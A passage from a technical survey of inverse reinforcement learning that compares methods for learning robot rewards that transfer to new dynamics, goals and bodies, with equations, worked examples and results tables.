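Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss after $n$ rounds shrinks as about $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors, if the first phase takes at most half the rounds. The error in the weights shrinks only as about $1/\sqrt n$, but near the true weights the loss grows with the square of that error. The rate depends on the number of identifiable directions, not on the number of environments on the list, which affects only the first phase. If only one environment on a list of 100 is informative, a learner that keeps cycling through the list gets 99% of its demonstrations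 from uninformative environments.

The bound has an extra term for an environment that is not on the list. This term covers reward differences that matter in the new environment but that none of the listed ones can reveal, such as the value of waiting in A when every listed wiring forces the robot to leave. However many demonstrations are collected, the term shrinks only if the list is changed to include environments that reveal more of these differences.

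Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, after 100 demonstrations in environments with 20 states and five actions. One kind of training list contained ten environments that all differed from each other by similar amounts. The other kind mixed near-duplicates with very unusual environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
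|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after taking turns | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier active method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Under new dynamics, a reward learned in one environment did worse than a cloned policy. Learning a reward had an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. When the available environments varied evenly, using each in turn gave nearly all of the benefit. Actively choosing among them mattered more when some were far more informative than others.

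Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most on a set of 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three goals of unknown value. Active choice from the start reached the same worst loss with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. However, this version skips the first phase, so the proof doesn't cover it. The two-phase version caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. It took turns for a third of its rounds, too few to visit each of the 100 mazes once and far fewer than the proof requires to guarantee a reliable estimate.

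The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach had the same reward. Keeping only the mazes that the expert could solve would have discarded this information.

All these environments are small enough to solve exactly. The features gave the learner a separate weight for each entry in the reward table, so assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features did not rule out any reward table. A robot with a camera needs a much shorter list of features. Villin and colleagues suggest taking them from the last hidden layer of a neural network, but the proof would then apply only if the true reward were a weighted sum of the features that layer had learned.

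## What an encoder must keep and discard

Features from a neural network can express the true reward only if the network's encoder has kept the right information. Let $\phi(s)$ be the latent vector for state $s$ and $g$ the decoder, so that the learned reward is $g(\phi(s))$. This reward has to meet two requirements before it can transfer:

- **Sufficiency:** the encoder keeps every difference between states that the true reward depends on. If two states share a latent vector, they must have the same true reward.
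- **Invariance:** the learned reward doesn't depend on features that are irrelevant to the true reward and change between training and use.

### Two docks and a lamp

Suppose the corridor robot can drive to either of two docks. They look the same except for a small light, which is on only if the dock has power. Reaching the powered dock is worth 1 and reaching the dead one is worth 0. If the encoder drops the light, both docks get the same latent vector, so the decoder has to give them the same reward $c$. With equal weight on the two docks and squared error, training minimises

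$$\tfrac12(1-c)^2+\tfrac12(0-c)^2$$

The best value is $c=0.5$, which leaves an average error of 0.25. More data or a larger decoder can't reduce this error, because the encoder has already discarded the difference between the docks. If the dead dock is one step away and the powered dock is two, the learned returns are 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The robot therefore drives to the dead dock and earns nothing, although it could have earned 0.9 at the powered one.

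The reward's encoder can discard some information the robot needs to act, such as where the walls are, because the policy can get that information from its own input.

Now suppose that a lamp was on in every demonstration and throughout training. Let $d$ be 1 when the robot is docked and $b$ be 1 when the lamp is on, and let both be 0 otherwise. The rewards $d$ and $d\times b$ are equal in every state in the training data, but when the lamp is off, $d\times b$ is 0 even if the robot is docked. The problem is worse if the lamp was on in the expert's demonstrations but off during the learner's own runs. A discriminator can then distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's runs by the lamp alone, and the learned reward may depend on the lamp instead of on docking.

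The demonstrations can't show whether the lamp matters, because the expert may want the robot to dock only when the lamp is on. A method that discards the lamp therefore needs information from another source. XIRL, for example, uses videos of different bodies doing the same task.

An encoder can easily meet either requirement alone. It is sufficient if it copies its input, and invariant if it gives every state the same latent vector.

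### Encoders that reconstruct or predict

The simplest approach is to train the encoder on a general task and hope that it keeps the information the reward depends on. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2018), Aaron Tucker, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell put an autoencoder in front of AIRL's reward network. On Catcher, a simple game about catching falling objects, this did much better than a reward network given raw pixels. On the Atari racing game Enduro, the policy scored points but fell short of the expert. This may be because Enduro's scenery changes with the weather and the time of day, while the cars that matter for the score take up few pixels.

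A world model learns by prediction instead of reconstruction. Its encoder compresses each observation into a latent vector, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent vector from the current one and the action. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024) trains such a model without reconstructing images, learns action-values on the latent vectors from demonstrations, and computes rewards from those values.

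Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, brought this design to real robots. Their method, MPAIL2, trains the encoder and the dynamics network to minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H}\rho^{k}\,\|\hat z_{t+k}-z_{t+k}\|^2$$

where $\hat z_{t+k}$ is the prediction $k$ steps ahead, $z_{t+k}$ is the latent vector of what the robot then observed, and $\rho=0.95$ makes distant errors count for less. A separate reward network takes two consecutive latent vectors. Training raises its output on the demonstrations and lowers it on everything the robot has done so far. The robot acts by imagining several hundred short plans and favouring those with the highest predicted return.

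An encoder that gave every observation the same latent vector would make the prediction loss zero. To prevent this collapse, Han and colleagues hold the target $z_{t+k}$ fixed during each update, among other measures. On real data the latent vectors did not collapse, although they had only about a dozen effective dimensions out of 512.

When Han and colleagues also trained the encoder on the reward and value losses in simulation, the average number of successes fell from 244 to 100. In four of five runs, the latent vectors of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of the training. The encoding was then insufficient for the whole task, because the reward could no longer separate the demonstrations from the robot's own data.

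With ten demonstrations and no recorded actions, MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place a block in under 40 minutes. It succeeded in 82% of trials at its best checkpoint and 68% at its last, compared with 12% for behavioural cloning, which did have the actions. On block pushing, cloning reached 94%, while MPAIL2 reached 100% at its best checkpoint and 62% at its last. When the placing direction was reversed, training that started from MPAIL2's trained weights reached 94% at its best checkpoint, compared with 53% from scratch. However, the reward network kept learning on the new task, so these results apply to co-trained rewards and reusable encoders, and don't show that a frozen reward would transfer.

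A world model also does nothing to make the reward invariant to details that don't matter for the task. It keeps whatever helps it predict the next latent vector, which can include irrelevant objects such as a lamp.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between its learned reward and the true one on four control tasks. The latent vectors therefore held much of the information that the true reward depended on, at least in the states used to calculate the correlations. These correlations don't establish whether a new policy could train on the learned reward.

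In the lamp example, the reward $d\times b$ has a correlation of exactly 1 with the true reward while the lamp stays on, but it still fails at night. A high correlation, like a low average error, can also hide a large error in a single state. If half of all states are worth 1 and half 0, a decoder that overrates one worthless state in a thousand by 3 still has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward.

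A low correlation doesn't prove that a reward is bad, either. In the earlier example with two buttons, the shaped reward trained the right policy in the original environment, even though its correlation with the true reward over the four entries in the table is only 0.33.

Han and colleagues found a more basic problem when they compared the average learned reward of each robot episode with the block's final distance from the goal. The correlation was strongly negative, as expected if the reward rises when the block is closer. But untrained reward networks produced correlations of similar size, some positive and some negative, because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's position. Training had made the correlation negative, but its size was no evidence that the reward followed the task.

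### One encoder for several tasks

Demonstrations from different environments can help make a reward invariant. They also narrow down which rewards fit the expert, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed for small environments. TraIRL, the method Gui and Doshi (2025) introduce in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, uses such demonstrations to train an encoder. It needs demonstrations of the same kind of task under at least two sets of dynamics, such as one simulated Half-Cheetah running with a disabled rear leg and another with a disabled front leg.

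All source tasks share one encoder $p(z|s)$, but each has its own decoder $q_i(s|z)$. The VAE part of the training maximises

$$\sum_{i}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_i(s_i|z)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z|s_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is a state from task $i$. Because each decoder can store the peculiarities of its own task, the shared latent vector has less need to hold them.

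Reconstruction alone has no connection to the expert's aims, so Gui and Doshi add a discriminator $D(z)$ that scores latent vectors. Training raises its average score on the expert's states and lowers it on the learner's, while a penalty keeps its slope close to 1. The encoder also trains on this objective, which encourages it to keep information that distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

The reward is a separate small network, $R(z)$. Each update raises the reward of latent vectors that the discriminator scores above average and lowers the reward of those below average. If two equally common vectors score 2 and 0, the average is 1, so the first gains as much reward as the second loses. When the learner matches the expert, an ideal discriminator gives every vector the same score and the reward stops changing. $R$ therefore keeps its learned values, whereas GAIL's reward becomes flat at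 this point.

Gui and Doshi then froze the encoder and the reward and trained a new policy on a healthy Half-Cheetah, without any demonstrations from it. The table shows scores by the true reward:

| | Rear leg disabled (source) | Front leg disabled (source) | Healthy (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| Without the VAE loss | 4,099 | 4,132 | 1,084 |
| Slope penalty of 1 instead of 10 | 4,646 | 4,602 | 3,228 |
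| I2L, an earlier method | 4,396 | 4,519 | 4,513 |
| Expert | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

The VAE loss made little difference on the source tasks but a very large difference on the new task. Transfer was also much weaker with only one source task. A reward learned from the Half-Cheetah with a disabled rear leg scored 3,159 on the healthy Half-Cheetah and 533 on the one with a disabled front leg.

As the third row shows, a weaker slope penalty gave higher scores on both source tasks but a much lower score on the new one. A designer who chose the penalty using only the source tasks would have picked the setting that did worse on the new task.

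TraIRL was also the best method on two new Ants with different pairs of disabled legs, scoring 2,918 and 3,157, compared with 3,369 and 3,591 for the experts. To find out what the encoder kept, Gui and Doshi changed one coordinate of the state at a time, and the latent vector changed most with the forward speed of the Ant's torso. Forward speed makes up most of the true reward in these tasks, and it means the same thing whichever legs are disabled.

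Their transfer theorem does not guarantee that the learned reward can train a good policy on a new task. It assumes that experts on the source and new tasks visit similar latent vectors, and that the policy learned on each source task visits nearly the same latent vectors as that task's expert. By the triangle inequality, the learned source policy then visits latent vectors close to those of the new task's expert. But an encoder that gives every state the same latent vector makes all these distances zero, so it satisfies the theorem even though the resulting reward is the same everywhere. The theorem addresses invariance but not sufficiency. It also compares the new task's expert with a policy trained on a source task, not with one trained on the new task.

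The assumption of similar latent vectors matters in practice. In one test, leg 0 was disabled in both source Ants but was the only working leg in the new one. TraIRL scored 152, compared with 1,655 for the expert. After Gui and Doshi adapted the encoder with one expert trajectory from the new Ant, the score rose to 1,397.

Changing the goal caused a different failure. Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a simulated robot that feeds a person and used it to train the robot to scratch an itch. They report a correlation of 0.86 between the transferred reward and the true one, but the policy scored −20.1, compared with −1.2 for an expert. It reached −3.8 only after they added a hand-designed bonus for reaching the itch. The encoder and the reward had been learned from source tasks that contained no information about where the new goal was.

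### Separate codes for dynamics and goals

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) allows both the dynamics and the goal to vary. For example, one set of demonstrations might show a robot with a weak leg walking slowly, and another might show a healthy robot running. The new task is to run with the weak leg, a combination that appears in neither set.

ConTraIRL uses two encoders. One produces a dynamics code $z_d$ and the other a goal code $z_g$, both vectors of length 1 or less. Training compares pairs of expert states. Two states match for the dynamics encoder if they have the same dynamics and the same phase, even if their goals differ. They match for the goal encoder if they have the same goal and phase, even if their dynamics differ. A phase is a stage of the behaviour, such as standing, walking or running. The loss for a pair of codes is

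$$\ell(z_i,z_j)=\begin{cases}1-z_i\cdot z_j & \text{if the states match}\\ \max(0,\;z_i\cdot z_j-\varepsilon) & \text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

With a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, two codes with a similarity of 0.6 cost 0.4 either way, so training pulls them together if they match and pushes them apart if they don't. A further loss separates the expert's codes from the learner's. The reward then measures similarity to the expert:

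$$r(s)=z_d\cdot\bar z_d+z_g\cdot\bar z_g$$

Here $\bar z_d$ is the average expert code for the same dynamics and phase, and $\bar z_g$ is the average for the same goal and phase. For the robot that has to run with a weak leg, $\bar z_d$ comes from the slow walk and $\bar z_g$ from the healthy run. If a state has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to these averages, its reward is 1.2.

The method needs a lot of information in advance. The environment has to provide labels for the dynamics, goal and phase of every state. The learner also receives "anchors", which are expert states from the new task. In the main experiments, the anchors make up 20% of one expert trajectory.

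On new combinations of goals and dynamics in four simulated locomotion tasks, ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return, while TraIRL reached 50% to 57%. When only the dynamics changed, the two methods performed about equally well. When Gui and colleagues replaced ConTraIRL's two encoders with one, its return fell to between 27% and 59% of the expert's on the three tasks they tested.

The anchors are just as important. These are the shares of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah for different numbers of anchors. PCIL, an earlier method, also rewards similarity to the expert's codes but doesn't separate dynamics from goals.

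| States from the new task's expert trajectory | ConTraIRL | PCIL | TraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With the most anchors, PCIL comes close to ConTraIRL without separating dynamics from goals, but TraIRL is further behind. With no anchors, none of the three methods works. ConTraIRL has a clearer lead in simulated care tasks with new combinations of goals and obstacles, succeeding 62% of the time compared with 31% for the next-best method.

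The separation is also incomplete, as each code still carries some of the information it should discard. Gui and colleagues trained small networks to predict the labels from the codes. The networks correctly predicted the goal from the dynamics code 43.6% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, and the dynamics from the goal code 34.5% of the time, where guessing gives 20%.

Even exact separation would guarantee success only if some policy can match both averages at once, which may be impossible if a robot with a weak leg can't run the way one with sound legs does. ConTraIRL also trains its policy in the new environment while the encoders are still changing, so its scores come from a reward trained alongside the policy, whereas TraIRL's original tests used a frozen reward.

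### Splitting a video with the help of an instruction

Language can supply some of the information that demonstrations lack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, use written instructions to separate what matters in a robot video from what doesn't. Their method, DiTaR, works in two stages:

1. An encoder compresses a short clip into a latent vector $z_{\mathrm{irr}}$. A decoder receives the start of the clip, $z_{\mathrm{irr}}$ and the instruction, and predicts the rest. The instruction already describes the task, so $z_{\mathrm{irr}}$ should fill up with other details, such as the lighting.
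2. Training freezes both networks and takes the instruction away from the decoder. A second encoder produces a vector $z_{\mathrm{rel}}$ to put in its place. To restore the prediction, $z_{\mathrm{rel}}$ has to recover from the video what the instruction used to provide.

Both stages minimise the squared prediction error plus a Kullback–Leibler penalty that limits how much the latent vector can hold.

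A third network then learns to predict $z_{\mathrm{rel}}$ from the preceding frames and the instruction. If $e_t$ is its error at time $t$, the reward is

$$r_t=\exp(-e_t)-\exp(-e_{t-\Delta t})$$

If the error falls from 1 to 0.5, the reward is 0.61 − 0.37 = 0.24. If the error rises back to 1, the robot loses the same 0.24, so it gains nothing by moving back and forth. Li and colleagues rescale this reward and add it to the environment's reward for success and an exploration bonus. The rescaled reward speeds up learning but doesn't have to define the task.

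On 12 simulated tasks from Meta-World, policies trained with DiTaR succeeded 94.3% of the time, compared with 56.8% without a learned reward and 65.2% with the best earlier learned reward. Removing the task-relevant latent vector lowered DiTaR's success rate to 67.2%. On four tasks from another benchmark, ManiSkill, policies trained with DiTaR succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a learned reward. In a real-robot experiment, Li and colleagues used each reward to label 150 recorded demonstrations and trained policies on those recordings alone. The policies trained with DiTaR succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 13 for the next-best reward.

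Li and colleagues also tested both requirements directly by altering expert videos and measuring how much the reward changed. A good reward should hardly change when the camera moves and should fall when events are out of order.

| Change to the video | Change in reward, simulated | Change in reward, real |
|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by 8 degrees | 28.3% | 4.3% |
| Strong change in lighting | 19.4% | 1.6% |
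| Nearby frames shuffled | 22.2% lower | 3.2% lower |
| Longer segments shuffled | 28.9% lower | 7.0% lower |

DiTaR's reward was less sensitive than any other learned reward to irrelevant changes in camera and lighting, but it was not much more sensitive than the others to relevant changes. Turning the camera still changed its reward more than shuffling nearby frames did, both in simulation and on real videos.

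The split also works only if the instruction covers everything the reward depends on. "Put the bottle on the plate" leaves out grip force and the arm's exact path. Those details help the decoder in the first stage, so they can end up in $z_{\mathrm{irr}}$, where the reward can't use them.

### Masks written by a language model

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify which parts of the state matter. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the state is a list of 19 numbers for positions and rotations. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the model writes a mask $m$ with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. A single reward network $r(s|\ell)$ takes both the state $s$ and the instruction $\ell$.

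The obvious way to use a mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. Hwang and colleagues instead leave the input alone and add a penalty to the maximum entropy IRL loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}|\ell)-r(s|\ell)\,\big|$$

The state $s^{(j)}$ is a copy of $s$ with random noise between 0 and 1 added to its $j$th number. Suppose the reward is linear and gives an irrelevant number a weight of 0.4. The noise averages 0.5, so this weight adds an average of 0.2 per state to the penalty, and training will shrink the weight unless the demonstrations strongly support it. The network still receives every number as input, but the penalty trains it to ignore the irrelevant ones.

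This matters because the masks sometimes include irrelevant numbers, which can undermine invariance, and sometimes leave out relevant ones, which can undermine sufficiency. If the input numbers a mask leaves out are set to zero, the encoder cannot recover the information they held.

| Instruction | Included numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were included |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
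| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

For the last row, a language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm had detoured around the laptop, the model changed "Stay away" to "Stay away from the laptop". The clarified instructions produced masks that were much more selective but left out slightly more of what mattered. The clarifications were correct 76% of the time.

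In simulation, a reward network without masks needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Zeroing the input worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The penalty worked with both kinds of mask.

Masked IRL needs a state made of separate, named quantities so that a language model can mark the ones that matter. A camera image has no single pixel for the laptop's position, so the language model would have nothing to mark. The quantities it marks must also be the ones that matter to the user.

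Hwang and colleagues tested Masked IRL on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. For preferences missing from the training data, the gap between the chosen trajectory and the best available one was 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with the network without masks, and 59% smaller with perfect masks. But they used the learned reward only to choose among recorded trajectories. They didn't train a policy on it, so the experiment didn't test whether optimizing the reward would lead a policy to states where the reward is wrong.

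## Training a new policy on a frozen learned reward

Choosing among recorded trajectories tests a reward only on the states in those trajectories. A new policy also reaches other states through its early mistakes. Alternating methods such as GAIL and AIRL train the reward poorly on those states, because they keep fitting it to a policy that has already improved and rarely visits them.

### Rewards that fit only the latest policy

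Suppose the corridor robot trains with an alternating method. At first it often presses back in the hall, so the discriminator lowers the reward for doing that. Once the robot always goes forward, the data no longer contains this mistake, and further updates that fit the network to other states can erase the penalty. This doesn't affect the trained robot, which no longer presses back, but a new robot presses back from the start and may now be rewarded for it.

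Fu and colleagues warned in an appendix to their AIRL paper that the final reward is hard to optimise from scratch because it overfits the latest policy's samples. To reduce this overfitting, they also trained the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem in rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short recordings, not from demonstrations. McKinney and colleagues trained a policy for the simulated HalfCheetah together with its reward for between 1 and 8 million steps, then froze the reward and trained new policies on it. With the same number of comparisons, longer training raised the first policy's true score but lowered the new policies' scores. After 8 million steps, most of the recordings showed good running, and few showed how bad running turns into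 good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this gap caused the new policies' failures, though longer training did not have the same effect in small tabular environments.

### EvIL's repairs to the reward

Sapora and colleagues built EvIL to fix the retraining failures they had found with a conventional method, a version of GAIL whose discriminator took only states as input and so needed no record of the expert's actions. The failures occurred on Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, four simulated robots from the standard MuJoCo control tasks. For each robot, the learner received 100 trajectories from an expert policy trained on the true reward for 50 million steps.

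Their repaired method, IRL++, makes three main changes. It keeps a buffer of trajectories from every earlier policy and trains the discriminators on all of them, so old mistakes stay in the data. It trains five policies and five discriminators in parallel, each discriminator on a different policy's data, and uses the discriminators' average output as the reward. It also resets the policies to random weights, less often as training goes on, so the reward has to guide untrained policies again after each reset.

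Averaging the discriminators reduces false peaks in states that the data don't cover. Suppose the best familiar state is worth 1, and one discriminator wrongly gives an unfamiliar state 3 while the other four give it 0. A new policy trained on the faulty discriminator alone would seek out the unfamiliar state, but the average reward there is only 0.6, below the familiar state's 1. McKinney and colleagues saw this effect in a small environment with two rooms, where the first policy rarely visited the outer room. New policies trained on a single reward network sometimes earned almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one, and the first policy's own performance hardly changed.

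Sapora and colleagues tested the repairs separately on Ant by measuring the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the states that the learner visited:

| | One policy and discriminator | Five of each |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Without the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Resets, no buffer | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Buffer, no resets | 0.21 | 0.43 |
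| Neither | −0.02 | 0.14 |

Resets helped most, and combined with five policies and discriminators they achieved nearly the full gain without the buffer. A larger reward network lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.51, so the original network was large enough to represent the expert's behaviour. The retraining results agreed with the correlation, which alone is weak evidence that a reward can train a policy. New policies trained in the original environment did much better with the repaired reward than with the conventional one, but still learned slowly on Walker and Ant.

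### Evolving a shaping term

EvIL speeds up this learning by adding a shaping term, computed from a potential function, to the frozen reward. The potential is usually the expert's value function, which turns the reward into an advantage. The best action then has the highest immediate reward, so the agent no longer needs to plan ahead. But a value network is accurate mainly in the states that the expert visits, and an untrained policy needs guidance in other states. Sapora and colleagues found that using the expert's value network as the potential helped on Ant but slowed learning on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid.

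EvIL instead searches directly for a potential that makes new policies learn quickly:

1. Add random noise to the potential's parameters $\theta$ to create 64 variants.
2. For each variant, train a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward plus the shaping term.
3. Add up the policy's scores after every update to get a total $A_i$, which is higher for a policy that improves sooner.
4. Move $\theta$ towards the variants with high totals, and repeat.

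The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $N$ is the number of variants, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in variant $i$, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose one variant has noise of +1 and its policy scores 0, 5 and 10, while another has noise of −1 and its policy scores 0, 0 and 10. Both policies end at the same level, but the totals are 15 and 10. The sum is 15 − 10 = 5, so $\theta$ increases.

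New policies trained with the evolved shaping term matched or outperformed the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant, they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the conventional reward.

The search required a lot of computation, with 300 generations of 64 variants, or 19,200 training runs, for each robot. For Hopper and Walker, each run covered only the first 20% of training, so the total for each robot equaled the experience of 3,840 full runs. Sapora and colleagues therefore recommend EvIL only when a reasonably accurate simulator is available and takes little computation to run, so that many runs in simulation can save a few in the real world. They suggest that a learned model of the environment might replace the simulator.

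The shaping term also can't correct the learned reward. The search has no access to the true reward, so it measures each policy's progress by the learned one. If the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour, a good shaping term helps a new policy learn that behaviour sooner.

### Random actions and altered limbs

Sapora and colleagues then trained new policies in changed versions of the Hopper, Walker and Ant environments that they had not used to infer the reward. In one test, a random action replaced the policy's action 5% of the time. Policies trained on the repaired reward did better than cloned ones, and the shaping term helped them learn faster and reach higher final scores.

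The other test changed the robots' bodies. For each robot, Sapora and colleagues generated ten variants with random limb sizes and joint ranges. Ant's leg segments varied in size from 0.05 to 0.11, so one segment could be more than twice as large as another. Cloned policies did much worse in this test than in the one with random actions. EvIL again did best, followed by the repaired reward without shaping.

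EvIL computes the shaping term from the states that the robot reaches, so the term doesn't favour the wrong policies when the dynamics change, although it may become less helpful. The learned reward could still favour the wrong policies. These tests support transfer to moderately different bodies in simulation when the reward is learned from plentiful demonstrations by an expert trained on the true reward. They don't show how large the gap between a simulator and a real robot can be before the reward fails.

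### Why earlier tests succeeded

EvIL's baseline failed even in the original environment, but seven years earlier AIRL's reward had trained a new policy for an Ant with two disabled legs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) reported a better result on a similar test. They froze the rewards learned from a healthy Ant and used them to train new policies for a crippled one, running five trials for each method. They also tested transfer by moving the wall in a small maze, where scores closer to zero are better.

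| Reward | Crippled Ant | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|
| Qureshi and colleagues' method | 348 | −7.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 176 | −8.1 |
| AIRL, state and action | 46 | −19.3 |
| True reward | 433 | −5.0 |

Qureshi and colleagues add empowerment to AIRL, a measure of how much an agent's next action can influence the next state. In the corridor's hall, the two commands lead to different positions, so the robot's command can be identified from the next state, and the empowerment is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. On the dock, every command leaves the robot in place, so the empowerment is 0. The method uses empowerment both as the potential in AIRL's shaping term and as an extra incentive for the policy. They argue that the incentive stops the policy from settling too early into a narrow copy of the demonstrations, so the reward is learned from more varied behaviour.

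"Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning" attributes the lower score of state-only AIRL to the lack of a penalty for large motor forces. Without that penalty, the crippled Ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. But a reward that depends on the action can also contain shaping from the old dynamics, and using empowerment as the shaping potential doesn't remove it. If the discriminator reaches its optimum, the reward contains every part of the expert's advantage that the empowerment term doesn't account for. The result is therefore good evidence that the reward transfers to this changed body, but it doesn't guarantee transfer to others.

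The results seem to conflict partly because the papers use different baselines. In both Fu and colleagues' experiment and Qureshi and colleagues' version of it, policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 41% as high as policies trained on the true reward. This is a success compared with a copied policy that can't move forward, but Sapora and colleagues compared their policies with the expert and would have counted it as a failure.

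The rewards also differed. AIRL separates the reward from a shaping term, whereas EvIL's baseline uses the discriminator itself as the reward. In the robot experiments, AIRL's reward was a linear function of its inputs, so it was much less prone to false peaks than Sapora and colleagues' network with two hidden layers of 128 units. AIRL also trained against samples from 20 earlier rounds, a small version of EvIL's buffer. Nobody varied all these choices in one experiment, so their separate effects are unknown.

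### The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that AIRL's results also depend on the algorithm that trains the policy. It compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from the policy's recent runs, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds a bonus for randomness. When SAC trained the policy alongside the reward, the policy imitated the expert faster and better than with PPO. But new policies trained on the reward learned with SAC did poorly in changed environments, whichever algorithm trained them.

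Learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC worked best. Zhang and colleagues tested this combination in three pairs of mazes and on two altered Ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. In all five tests, it performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Training the new policy with PPO on the same frozen rewards worked less well, though it still beat most other methods in the simplest maze. So a poor retraining score can come from a weak optimiser as well as from a bad reward.

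The success also didn't depend on freezing the reward at one particular step. Zhang and colleagues took six rewards from the last million steps of training in a maze and six from the last million steps on Ant, and all twelve transferred well.

They explain SAC's poor rewards with a theorem. If the true reward $r$ depends only on the state, the reward that AIRL recovers with SAC is

$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s) + \gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi^*(a'|s')]$$

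where $f$ is some function of the state, $\alpha$ is SAC's temperature and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. With PPO, the last term is missing. This term depends on how the expert behaved under the old dynamics, so it can mislead a policy under new ones. If the expert has two equally good actions in the next state and picks each half the time, the term is 0.9 × ln 0.5 = −0.62 at a temperature of 1.

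The theorem is probably only part of the explanation. It assumes an expert who maximises the ordinary return, and in a finite MDP such an expert needs only one action in each state. If the expert always takes that action, its log-probability is 0 and the extra term vanishes. Fu and colleagues instead assume that the expert also values randomness, so the bonus appears on both sides of the equation and cancels.

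Coverage may matter more, because SAC brings the policy close to the expert sooner and the reward is then trained on fewer mistakes. In McKinney and colleagues' experiment, a better first policy likewise produced a worse reward. The transfer scores can't distinguish this explanation from the theorem's, but a test that added EvIL's resets to AIRL with SAC could.

A new policy can also get worse if it trains on the frozen reward for too long. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human preferences to correct faulty hand-written rewards, then trained new policies on the frozen results. The policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose task deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for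 the repair and the new policy's training.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Even the sign of a reward can decide what a new policy learns if its actions can end the episode. Suppose the corridor robot's run ends as soon as it reaches the dock. A fully trained GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the frozen reward $-\log(1-D)$ is 0.69 for every step. The robot can dock in two steps or go back and forth forever:

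$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Dock:}\quad & 0.69 + 0.9\times 0.69 = 1.3\\
\text{Never dock:}\quad & 0.69 \div (1-0.9) = 6.9
\end{aligned}$$

The robot therefore avoids the dock. With the reward $\log D$, every step gives a reward of −0.69, so the best policy is to dock immediately. In both cases the reward's sign determines the behaviour, because the reward contains no information about the expert.

A reward that does recognise the expert's actions can have the same problem. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a perfect discriminator that gives a reward $R$ for the expert's action and 0 for any other. From the doorway, docking earns $R$. Going back and then forward again, over and over, earns

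$$0.9R + 0.9^3R + 0.9^5R + \dots = \frac{0.9R}{1-0.9^2} = 4.7R$$

The loop wins whenever the discount factor is above 0.62, and most applications use a value close to 1.

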